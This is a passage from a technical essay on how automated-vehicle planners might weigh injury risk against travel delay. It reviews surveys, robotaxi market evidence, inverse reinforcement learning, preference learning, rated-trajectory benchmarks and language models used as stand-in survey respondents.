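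Liu and colleagues inferred the multiple of four to five by comparing two separate groups. According to FenderBender's *Survey Says Autonomous Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities*, they recruited a convenience sample in Tianjin, China, and randomly gave half of it questions about human-driven vehicles and the other half questions about self-driving ones. Each question stated a risk, such as one death per so many kilometres, and respondents picked one of four answers from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers then related acceptance to the logarithm of the risk in each group, and compared the risks that the two groups accepted equally often.

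This method can turn a small difference in attitude into a large multiple. Suppose that cutting a risk tenfold raises acceptance by only 10 percentage points, and that acceptance of self-driving cars is 7 points lower than of human-driven cars at every level of risk. Self-driving cars would then have to be five times as safe to be accepted equally. If the same tenfold cut raised acceptance by 20 points, they would have to be only 2.2 times as safe. Scope insensitivity inflates the multiple even if people's distrust of machines stays the same.

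A demanded safety level isn't a trade-off weight either. It limits the total risk without saying how much delay anyone would accept to reduce it. A car that never gets drunk or tired might be four times as safe as a human driver at the same speeds, and its exchange rate wouldn't have to change at all. If the car could become safer only by slowing down, the rate would have to rise a great deal. Suppose injury risk rises with the fourth power of speed, as fatal crashes roughly do. At the speed that minimises the combined cost of delay and risk:

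exchange rate = trip time ÷ (4 × injury risk per trip)

Cutting the risk to a quarter by slowing down means driving at 71% of the original speed, which makes the trip 41% longer. The exchange rate then rises to about 5.7 times its original value (1.41 × 4). The same public demand could therefore fit an unchanged weight or one almost six times as high, depending on how engineers meet it.

In 2018, Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020, *Death by automation*) instead asked 412 people in The Hague and Delft to make trade-offs between transport policies for 2045, when automated cars would make up half of traffic. Each policy listed the yearly deaths from each of three causes (conventional cars, technical failures of automated cars, and deliberate misuse such as hacking) and a reduction in average travel time.

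One group first read that conventional cars kill 600 people a year in the Netherlands and automated cars kill none. These respondents gave a death from a technical failure 1.54 times the weight of a death caused by a conventional car, and a death from misuse 2.22 times. An earlier Dutch survey had found weights of about 4 and 5.5. At a weight of 1.54, automated cars are an improvement if their technical failures cause fewer than 65 deaths for every 100 conventional-car deaths they prevent. A requirement that automated cars be four to five times as safe would allow only 20 to 25.

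The second group read forecasts in which automated cars already caused between 80 and 170 deaths a year through technical failures. Its weight on such a death was 1.12, not significantly different from 1, but its weight on a death from misuse was still 1.71. Huang and colleagues suggest that people will put less extra weight on deaths from technical failures as automated cars cause more of them. That is possible, but people could react very differently to years of news reports about robotaxi deaths than to forecasts in a questionnaire, and 41% of the second group said they hadn't considered the forecasts.

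The answers also imply an exchange rate between deaths and travel time, but it is probably much less reliable than the relative weights on different kinds of death. Cutting average travel time by one percentage point was worth about 3.6 conventional deaths a year to the first group and 2 to the second. If the Dutch spend three billion hours a year in cars (a round figure for illustration), one percentage point is 30 million hours. A death is then equivalent to about 8 million hours in the first group and 15 million in the second, at least 20 times the figure from Schoeters and colleagues. Respondents saw percentages, not hours, and the researchers had included travel time partly to stop people from just adding up the deaths.

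*Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles* (Egner, 2024) has the same problem. Egner asked people recruited through Facebook and LinkedIn how acceptable automated trucks would be if they changed traffic jams, minor injuries, and major or fatal injuries by various percentages. A 1% rise in minor injuries lowered acceptance as much as a 1.2% rise in traffic jams. If trucks cause a million hours of jams and 1,000 minor injuries a year, one minor injury is equivalent to 1,200 hours of jams. If they cause only 100 minor injuries, each is equivalent to 12,000 hours, and respondents had no way of knowing which case was closer to the truth.

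Their answers also depended more on whether things got worse than on how much worse. In the model that fitted best, a rise from 0% to 5% mattered as much as a rise from 5% to 35%. Egner excluded 116 people who gave the same answer every time, and 47 answers that rejected trucks even though the trucks would reduce jams and injuries of every kind. Some of those answers may have been careless, but others may have come from people who object to driverless trucks however safe they are, an objection that no weight on injury can represent.

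More recent evidence suggests that liability matters as well as safety. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, offered 1,032 Koreans hypothetical self-driving cars that differed in price, accident probability, personalisation, whom they would protect in a crash and who would be liable. People preferred cars that were less likely to have accidents, and cars for which the manufacturer or software developer would be liable instead of the driver. Whether the car protected its driver or a pedestrian had no significant effect on average. A buyer who expects to pay for a crash has a financial reason to want a safer car, so an analyst who attributes the whole preference for safety to fear of injury will give injury too much weight.

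### What an hour costs a passenger

Economists have a simple account of why automation might make delay cheaper. Correia, de Looff and colleagues (2019), in *On the impact of vehicle automation on the value of travel time*, start from a standard model in which a person divides the day between work, leisure and travel:

value of an hour of travel time = wage + enjoyment of work − enjoyment of travel

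Enjoyment is measured in euros per hour and is negative for unpleasant activities. Someone who earns €20 an hour, and whose enjoyment is −€2 an hour for work and −€5 for travel, would pay 20 − 2 + 5 = €23 to save an hour of travel. If this person can do paid work in the car, the trip no longer costs them wages, so the wage drops out of the formula and saving an hour is worth only −2 + 5 = €3. Leisure in the car doesn't remove the wage from the formula, because the model assumes that people need income to enjoy their free time, and watching a film on the way to work earns nothing.

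Correia and colleagues then tested the theory on about 500 Dutch respondents, who chose between a conventional car, an automated car with an office interior and one with a leisure interior for their commute. The table applies the results to the European exchange rate. Its last column also applies Huang and colleagues' weight of 1.54, assuming that people weigh minor injuries caused by machines in the same way as deaths.

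| Car | Value of an hour | Hours per minor injury | With the weight of 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | €7.47 | 1,150 | – |
| Automated, office interior | €5.50 | 1,560 | 2,410 |
| Automated, leisure interior | €8.17 | 1,050 | 1,620 |

With both adjustments, a car full of people working takes the slower route in the two-route example, while a car full of people watching films takes the faster one by a small margin. The reduction for the office interior is much smaller than the theory allows. Many jobs are hard to do in a car, and an employer may not count the commute as working time.

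Distrust of the machine may also raise the value of travel time. A separate sample answered the same questions about a car with a chauffeur, and valued travel time less than the people who imagined an automated car. Correia and colleagues attribute the difference to distrust. If they are right, part of the €5.50 is what passengers would pay to get out of a car that worries them. An engineer who uses that figure and also raises the weight on injury because of distrust counts the distrust twice, in opposite directions. The higher value of time lowers the exchange rate, while the higher weight on injury raises it. Taking the value of time from the chauffeur version would avoid the double counting.

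Another way to handle fear is to give it its own term in the score. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched short videos of automated driving on a motorway and rated the most dangerous moment in each. From these ratings, the researchers estimated how perceived risk rose and fell during each manoeuvre. The estimates differed by about 0.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the continuous ratings of 25 people in a driving simulator.

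Clips with the same peak rating could differ a lot in how long the unease lasted. A planner that penalises only the worst moment would penalise a brief fright and a long spell of tailgating equally if their peaks matched. But the ratings don't provide a weight for trading comfort against time, since nobody had to give anything up for a calmer ride. Avoiding a manoeuvre that scores 7 might be worth ten seconds of delay, or ten minutes. Felt risk is also a poor substitute for the probability of injury. A planner that equated them would add delay to avoid manoeuvres that look alarming, and do too little to avoid dangers that passengers don't notice.

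### What robotaxi riders reveal

People no longer have to imagine riding in a self-driving car. Robotaxis account for an estimated 15% of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to figures from the data company YipitData reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to a Gridwise analysis reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

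These riders are making real choices, but it is hard to tell what they are paying for. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warns that a ride with Zoox, another robotaxi company, could cost more than an Uber. Suppose someone pays $3 more for a robotaxi and waits four minutes longer. If their time is worth $20 an hour, they have given up the equivalent of $4.33. If they believe the robotaxi lowers their chance of injury by 1 in 100,000, and care about nothing else, they value avoiding an injury at $433,000 or more, or about 21,700 hours of their time. If they just want to be alone in the car, their choice doesn't show how much they value avoiding an injury.

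Riders' beliefs about the risk are also uncertain, and for deaths this is unavoidable. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that autonomous vehicles have driven far fewer miles than strong statistical claims about fatal crashes require. An analyst therefore has no firm probability to divide by when inferring what riders would give up to avoid a death.

Subscriptions that shorten the wait look like better evidence about the value of time, but the estimate depends on how often members ride and how much time they save. Waymo (2026) introduced a membership called Premier, which gives frequent riders priority when the app assigns cars and 10% back on trips. It costs $29.99 a month and also includes free cancellations (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Someone who takes fifteen $20 rides a month gets the whole fee back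 in credit, so we can't infer the value of their time from the subscription. A member who takes five such rides gets $10 back and pays about $20 for the other benefits. That works out to $80 per hour saved if priority saves three minutes a ride, or $24 if it saves ten. Both estimates are too high if the rider also wanted the free cancellations. Members are also a select group, because Waymo invites only people who already ride often.

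Complaints are weaker evidence than purchases of how riders value risk and time. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Riders who complain about a slow or hesitant car give up nothing, and they notice the delay but not the injury it may have prevented. Satisfied passengers have little reason to write in. Waymo's explanation for its more assertive style suggests that some of the pressure for faster driving also comes from people stuck behind the car. Complaints about slowness can help engineers find where the car waits unnecessarily, but they can't be used to determine how much risk to accept to reduce waiting.

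Tesla's speed profiles seem to offer the most direct evidence, since a driver who selects Mad Max instead of Sloth has asked for a faster car. There are several reasons not to read an exchange rate from that choice:

- A driver who never opens the menu keeps the preset profile, whatever their preferences.
- The driver supervises the car and can brake, and may accept a speed that they wouldn't accept as a passenger with no pedals.
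- The choice mixes concern about injury with concern about speeding fines and a taste for a certain driving style, which reward-learning studies try to measure.
- The driver may not know how many minutes a faster profile saves or how much risk it adds.

A manufacturer could remove some of these problems by randomising the default among acceptably safe profiles and showing the expected travel time and injury risk before each trip. If drivers mostly kept the default they were given, their settings would be no guide to their preferences. If they switched profiles in proportion to the time and risk displayed, their settings would be better evidence than any survey of passengers so far, though they would still reflect only the views of the person in the car.

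### Risk that falls on people outside the car

A pedestrian or cyclist bears some of the danger from a faster car but gets none of the saved time. Most early research on this conflict concerned unavoidable crashes. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) summarises a well-known 2016 finding that people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger if that saved several pedestrians, but were much less willing to buy such a car. Researchers call this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles.

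The dilemma seems to be milder when the chance of harm is small. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in a preprint also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed Germans a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was least likely in the middle position, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by roughly two steps for each extra person. This raised the overall chance of a crash but lowered the chance of hitting the fuller vehicle. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle put them in more danger.

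The participants probably understood this. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the middle as the safest position for themselves. But of the 4,104 people who began the original survey, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and took part, so the results leave out more than half of them. The choices were also hypothetical, and people tend to be kinder when kindness requires no real sacrifice, as they were in the experiment with electric shocks.

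*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed both the probability and the severity of a crash, and the social dilemma disappeared. In the earlier research, German participants gave cyclists slightly more room than motorists, although a collision would have killed either. In the larger study, participants in none of the countries favored cyclists beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify.

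These results support counting an injury equally, whether it happens to a passenger or a cyclist. They don't show how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, because moving a car sideways causes no delay. People across eight countries agreed on how to share out a risk, but they may still disagree widely about how large the total risk should be.

Protecting others can mean speeding up as well as slowing down. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that considered only the car's own risk, only the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with considering only the car's own risk, averaging raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a junction, the averaging planner waited for a vehicle that the own-risk planner would have turned in front of. When merging, it accelerated into a narrow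 gap if other drivers could easily predict its movements, and dropped back if they couldn't. Considering only the risk to others gave the worst overall result, because it put so much risk on the car. The other simulated vehicles never reacted to the car, so the percentages may not hold in real traffic.

Other researchers have tried to estimate a complete set of ethical weights from the public. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students. Each made 24 choices between two actions by an automated vehicle, with the option of choosing neither. The actions differed in six attributes:

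- physical harm
- psychological harm
- the victim's responsibility for the situation
- how much of a full life the victim had already had
- whether the car broke the law
- environmental harm

The resulting model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. People rarely refused both actions, so guessing randomly between the two would have been right almost half the time.

The model's structure matters as much as its accuracy. If one action risks serious injury or death and the other risks at most a minor injury, a fixed rule picks the second, regardless of the other attributes. The weights apply only when both actions fall in the same injury group. In the milder group, the difference between no injury and a minor one was worth 1.12 units, slightly more than high environmental harm (1.00) or a severe violation of the law by the car (0.99). The outcomes in these choices were certain, so the weights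 do not show how people would treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of each outcome.

The model has no weight for delay. Time delay was on the researchers' list of ten candidate attributes, but they kept only the five that earlier participants had consistently ranked as most relevant, and added environmental harm. People understandably ignore lateness when someone is about to get hurt, but a planner faces delay on every trip and serious harm on very few. An engineer who adopted these weights would have to supply one for delay, and nothing in the data would constrain it. Estimating that weight would require a new experiment that includes delay.

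### Combining different people's valuations

Even with perfect measurements, a designer would have to choose a single trade-off between injury and delay for the car, although people weigh the two differently. For example, five people might consider a minor injury equivalent to 300, 600, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 hours of delay.

| Way of combining them | Hours per minor injury | Choice in the two-route example |
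|---|---|---|
| Average of hours per injury | 2,780 | slower |
| Median | 1,000 | faster |
| Average of injuries per hour, converted back | 758 | faster |

The top and bottom rows average the same opinions, one as hours per injury and the other as injuries per hour, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either. The median doesn't depend on that choice, and it matches how a majority would vote, since three of the five want the faster route. But it doesn't reflect how strongly the most cautious people feel, and in the British gambles it was zero for injuries that heal completely.

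Averaging amounts of money adds a different distortion. A wealthy passenger might value an hour at $60, while a poorer pedestrian would pay $2.50 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury. Saving ten minutes is worth $10 to the passenger, so a car that uses each person's own values takes the faster route and puts the pedestrian at risk. With the official US values for everyone, saving ten minutes is worth $3.63 and avoiding the risk is worth $4.11, so the car takes the slower route. Using individual values would make cars drive more dangerously through poor neighbourhoods than rich ones. Using the same values for everyone prevents that, and asking people to trade hours directly against risk removes much of the effect of income.

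Krügel's dissertation lists several of critics' objections to using public preferences at all: people answer from gut feeling, they may be prejudiced, they have little experience of self-driving cars, and surveys collect votes without the reasons behind them. Krügel replies that the people who use the roads should have a say in how to distribute the risks. Prejudice is a serious worry when respondents choose whose life to save, but much less so when they judge how many minutes an injury is worth. Inexperience is a good reason to repeat the surveys as more people ride in these cars.

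A designer can also avoid a single number by letting passengers decide about their own risk and using a public rate for everyone else's:

cost of risk = passenger's risk × passenger's rate + others' risk × public rate

Suppose a passenger considers a minor injury as bad as losing 500 hours, while the public rate is 2,000 hours. The faster route saves ten minutes but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury.

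| Who bears the added risk | Cost of the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger | 3 minutes | faster |
| Half the passenger, half a cyclist | 7.5 minutes | faster |
| A cyclist | 12 minutes | slower |

The public rate could reasonably be higher than most passengers' own rates, because the cyclist hasn't agreed to the risk. Multiplying a typical rate of 1,000 hours by the 3.8-fold gap between accepting danger and paying for safety in the New Zealand survey would give a public rate of 3,800 hours. The car would then take the slower route even when the passenger and the cyclist shared the danger equally.

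Current law doesn't set the number. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares rules for automated driving and finds that those of the UN and the EU require the absence of unreasonable risk. The German rules sometimes seem to assume no risk at all, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the most consistent of the four, doesn't explicitly define risk. A regulator could define "unreasonable" by setting a minimum public rate and capping the risk that any single manoeuvre may impose on someone outside the car. Passengers could then freely choose only a few settings, because most ways of driving faster endanger both them and people on the street.

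## Learning weights from driving and from comparisons

Surveys about injury depend on people making sense of figures such as a 1 in 10,000 chance. Robotics researchers often avoid such figures altogether. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from recorded driving to a set of weights under which that driving looks close to the best available. Preference learning shows people pairs of manoeuvres, asks which one they prefer, and fits weights to their answers. Both methods produce a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training or planning. (A cost function is the same rule with the sign reversed.)

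### Working backwards from driving

Take a driver who comes up behind a cyclist. The driver can squeeze past at once with one metre of clearance, or wait six seconds and pass with two metres. A common version of inverse reinforcement learning, called maximum entropy, assumes that drivers usually choose low-cost trajectories but sometimes don't:

P(trajectory) = exp(−cost of trajectory) ÷ sum of exp(−cost) over all possible trajectories

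The cost is a weighted sum, as in a planner. Suppose each second of delay adds 0.5 to it. The best-fitting weights then make the extra metre worth 6.8 seconds of delay if drivers wait in 60 of 100 such encounters, and 10.4 seconds if they wait in 90.

Real driving offers far more than two options, so software has to find the weights by trial and error. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for an off-road vehicle that people drive remotely. Their software starts with a map of penalties for crossing different ground and simulates where a vehicle using the map would go. It then lowers the penalty for ground that human operators crossed more often than the simulated vehicle, and raises it for ground they crossed less often.

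The method assumes that the driver considered and rejected every available trajectory they didn't take. A driver who waited behind a cyclist because they hadn't noticed the gap will therefore seem to care a lot about clearance. The weights also reflect drivers' mistakes about how much time they save and how much danger they add.

### Learning from one comparison

Preference learning gives researchers control over the options. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use this formula for the probability that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

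P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w · [φ(A) − φ(B)]))

Here φ lists a trajectory's features, such as seconds of delay and metres of clearance, and w lists their weights. This is the logit model from route-choice surveys, with trajectories in place of routes.

Suppose the software considers three possible weights for a metre of clearance and initially treats them as equally likely. A second of delay has a weight of 0.5, as before. The software shows someone the two ways of passing the cyclist, and the person prefers to wait.

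| Value of a metre of clearance | Probability before | Chance of preferring to wait | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 33% | 12% | 9% |
| 5 seconds | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| 10 seconds | 33% | 88% | 64% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance of the answer if that value is correct, then divided by 46%, the overall chance of that answer. The average estimate rises from 5.7 to 7.9 seconds per metre.

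As in Lepird's aircraft study, the software then searches for the most informative next question. Asking about a one-second wait for the extra metre would probably provide little information, because the model now predicts that 93% of answers would favour waiting. Asking about an eight-second wait would be more informative, because the model predicts that either answer is about equally likely.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed this approach for driving. Their software generates new pairs of trajectories, designed so that each answer rules out as many candidate weights as possible. In simulated driving, it found the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not generate new ones. Bıyık and Sadigh later generated ten questions at a time, because people otherwise had to wait while the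 software generated each one.

Bıyık and Sadigh judge the learned weights by their alignment with the true ones, which equals 1 when the two sets have the same proportions. Alignment can be close to 1 even when an exchange rate is badly wrong. If the true weights are 1 on delay and 10 on clearance, and the software learns 0.5 and 10, the exchange rate is twice what it should be, but the alignment is still 0.999.

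### Why the data contain so little about injury

An engineer who knows that someone values a metre of clearance at 7.9 seconds still doesn't know how they value avoiding an injury. If the extra metre lowers the chance of a minor injury by one in a million, 7.9 seconds per metre implies about 2,200 hours per injury avoided. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000, the figure is about 220 hours. The person saw neither probability and may simply dislike close passes.

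Most learned driving rewards use proxies like this. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes seven features, including the car's position in its lane, its distance from other cars and its speed, but none that measures injury. When the researchers created 7,000 comparisons, they also excluded reward functions that would encourage the car to crash. This was sensible, since we already know that people don't want to crash. But comparisons between reasonable manoeuvres provide very little information about how bad a crash is.

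Recorded driving has the same gap. Suppose a driver could save a moment by taking a path that is certain to end in a crash. With the weights in the cyclist example and a crash penalty equal to just 40 seconds of delay, the model predicts that drivers will take this path about once in 485 million opportunities. With a penalty equal to 1,000 hours, it predicts that they will practically never take it. No realistic set of recordings could distinguish the two penalties.

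Drivers do accept small risks, and those choices ought to contain more information, but danger usually comes with other things people dislike. Suppose following the car in front more closely would save a driver nine seconds, but would be less comfortable and add a one-in-a-million chance of a minor injury. If the driver is indifferent between the two distances, the discomfort and the injury risk together count as much as nine seconds of delay, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

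| Discomfort | Injury risk | Hours per minor injury | Choice in the two-route example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 | faster |
| 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 833 | faster |
| 0 seconds | 9 seconds | 2,500 | slower |

All three explanations fit the driving equally well. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which comfort and danger don't vary together, such as passing a traffic cone and a pedestrian at the same distance. Even then, passing close to the pedestrian may feel worse for reasons other than the risk of injury.

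Adding recordings of real crashes could make the estimate worse. The maximum-entropy model treats a driver's actions as choices, so a crash caused by a moment's inattention looks like evidence that the driver didn't mind crashing much.

Engineers can instead estimate the injury probability of every trajectory and include it as a feature. The method then produces an exchange rate, but if the estimated probabilities are ten times too high, the value of avoiding an injury will be ten times too low. The rate is also valid only if people knew the probabilities. Researchers could show the probability beside each manoeuvre, but this would turn the comparison back into a stated choice experiment, where people have difficulty with small probabilities.

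### People prefer a calmer car than their own driving suggests

Even a perfect model of someone's driving may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 9.6-mile course, and in a later session rode through parts of it as passengers in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out quirks in the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

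On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between preferred style and perceived own style was 0.86, compared with 0.40 between perceived and actual style. A passenger who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore prefer one that drives more defensively than they do.

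Making every learned weight a little more cautious wouldn't fix this, because the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others people chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own. One participant complained that the car left more room than they would have, when it was copying exactly what they had done. The defensiveness score also combines distances, speeds and braking on a common scale, so it doesn't measure how much delay people would accept for a calmer ride.

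The sample was small and young, and the simulator didn't move, but a larger survey had a similar result. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports that most of the 352 people surveyed by Florida Atlantic University researchers wanted a self-driving vehicle to drive like them, but less aggressively.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposes using both demonstrations and comparisons. Good demonstrations are hard to get, and learning from comparisons is slow because each answer only picks one of two options. For a car, recorded driving could supply a first guess at the weights, which passengers' comparisons could then correct. That would help with the mismatch in style, but neither source would include injuries.

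### Scores from trained raters

Companies now collect human judgments of driving on a much larger scale. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual situations, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road. In a test of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules and then human reviewers kept about 0.03% of the distance. For part of the dataset, trained raters scored three possible five-second trajectories in each situation from 0 to 10.

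The raters follow a fixed guide. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

Read literally, the guide treats one safety fault as being as bad as two efficiency faults. If an efficiency fault wastes five seconds, a safety fault is equivalent to losing ten. If a typical safety fault also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a minor injury, avoiding one such injury is worth 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, compared with 1,885 hours at official US values. Waymo doesn't claim that this rate is right, and the guide is meant for ranking trajectories, not valuing injuries. But it applies the same basic deduction to collisions and near misses, because both count as safety faults.

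The benchmark built on these ratings further reduces the differences between scores for the worst outcomes. A system's planned trajectory receives the score of a rated trajectory that it stays close to, and the score falls as the two move apart. The final score never falls below 4, so a plan that closely follows a trajectory rated 1 for hitting someone gets the same score as a plan that is merely unlike anything the raters saw.

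This matters more when developers train a system to maximise the score. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine used the score as its reward in reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, while AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. Poutine gained more from this stage of training and scored 7.99 against AutoVLA's 7.56. The researchers attribute Poutine's larger gain mainly to its reward.

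Researchers still use the benchmark, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists recent systems with scores of about 7.8 on Waymo's hidden test. A gain of 0.1 could come from avoiding a safety fault in 5% of situations or an efficiency fault in 10%. To tell whether a system has become safer, an engineer needs the faults reported by type as well as the average score.

### What people believe about the car

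Someone comparing two manoeuvres may also be thinking about whether the car can carry them out. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with two roads. One is short and runs along a cliff, while the other is longer and safer. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that steers unreliably should take the long one. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's preferences.)

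Standard models assume that people judge only what happens in the clips, or that they judge each action as if a perfect driver would take over afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that people imagine how this particular car is likely to drive. Their formula is still a logit, but each trajectory's score is the sum of how good each action would be if the car then drove as the person expects.

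People with the same values can therefore give different answers, just as drivers can choose different speeds because some misjudge the danger. Suppose two people both value avoiding a minor injury at the official 1,885 hours, and a close pass would save six seconds. One thinks the pass adds a one-in-a-million chance of injury, equivalent to 6.8 seconds, and prefers to wait. The other thinks the added chance is one in ten million, equivalent to 0.7 seconds, and prefers to pass.

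Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect with clips from a driving simulator. First, one group watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and left less room for error.

People who had seen a video of the car crashing chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the person who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers more often than the other person would, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, and they used only answers given with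 extreme confidence, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in an ordinary survey.

Ignoring the car's limits can make training worse. In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers trained an agent on artificial preferences and made some of its moves random.

| Share of random moves | Score when preferences assume perfect control | Score when preferences assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
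| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was unreliable, although at 10% the assumption of perfect control did better.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative clips of what the system does now before asking them to compare anything. Showing only its best moments would steer their answers. If the planner calculates injury probabilities itself, researchers should also ask people what risk they had in mind. Otherwise, people's distrust of the car will raise the weight on injury even if the planner's probabilities already account for the car's mistakes.

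### Questionnaires that rank people by caution

Asking people how cautious they are is a quicker way to personalise a vehicle. Meng and colleagues gave 15 remote operators a five-item questionnaire, scored from 5 to 25, about their confidence and how they balance efficiency against safety. The researchers classed the four people who scored 18 or more as aggressive and assigned them a setting of −0.9. They classed the five who scored 13 or less as conservative (+0.9) and the other six as neutral (0).

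The settings change how the software combines five candidate maps of cost and speed. The most cautious setting uses the highest cost and the lowest speed predicted for each patch of ground. This has a clear effect on the recommended driving:

| Setting | Minimum clearance | Average speed | Time for 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.18 metres | 1.07 m/s | 93 seconds |
| Neutral | 0.35 metres | 0.68 m/s | 147 seconds |
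| Conservative | 0.62 metres | 0.43 m/s | 233 seconds |

Each extra centimetre of clearance adds about 3.2 seconds per 100 metres between any two neighbouring settings. This rate describes the trade-off the software offers, which no operator agreed to. Someone who scored 13 might have wanted the extra clearance only if it took half as long, and someone who scored 14 might have accepted twice the delay.

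The questionnaire did predict something about how people drive. Routes planned with the aggressive setting were an average of 0.17 metres from those of an aggressive operator whose driving was not in the training data, compared with 0.61 metres for the conservative setting. The reverse test, on a conservative operator, gave similar results. But only one operator from each group was tested this way, so this is weak evidence about aggressive or conservative people in general.

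A caution score can rank people without measuring how much they differ. To turn it into a rate of exchange between time and risk, researchers would have to offer each person several amounts of delay for the same reduction in risk and find the delay at which that person is indifferent between accepting the offer and refusing it. The questionnaire could still save time by suggesting which delay to offer first.

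### Language models as stand-in respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun putting survey questions to language models. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer as travellers with different incomes, ages, education and reasons for travel. The model ranked 13 ways of making a trip that differed in cost, time and whether there were trucks on the road. When the trips used prices from an earlier survey of people, the model's answers implied an average value of travel time of $7.92 an hour, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56.

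Two results make the match less impressive. Increasing the imaginary traveller's wage from $15 to $50 an hour raised the value of time only from $6.74 to $8.77, a weaker response than researchers find in people. The estimate also depended heavily on the prices in the question. The next table applies the study's regression results to one profile, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business. The last column shows the official $41,100 for a minor injury divided by each value of time.

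| Average price of an hour saved in the options | Estimated value of an hour | Hours per minor injury |
|---|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 | 5,140 |
| $19.40 | $20 | 2,040 |
| $48.50 | $43 | 960 |

The estimated value of an hour stays close to the price the researchers offer. Yan and colleagues see this as a similarity to people, whose survey answers also shift with the prices offered. They may be right, but replacing people with the model would then keep one of the worst faults of surveys. In the two-route example, the car would take the slower route with the first two sets of prices and the faster route with the third.

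To study risk as well as time, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers choosing between routes with equal average times but different chances of delay. They estimated how strongly the simulated travellers disliked being late from their answers. The model fitted to these answers predicted the choices of real people in an earlier experiment slightly better than a model fitted to those people's own answers, with a total squared error of 0.068 against 0.081.

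The researchers, however, set the simulated travellers' attitudes to risk themselves. They wrote ten profiles, such as a cautious retired worker and a video blogger who embraces uncertainty, and created 300 travellers from each. When both routes could arrive early, the student and blogger profiles chose the riskier route every time, and three of the cautious profiles never did. Overall, 66% of choices were for the steadier route, but that majority depended on the mix of profiles the researchers chose. If students and bloggers had made up half the travellers instead of a fifth, the figure would have been 41%.

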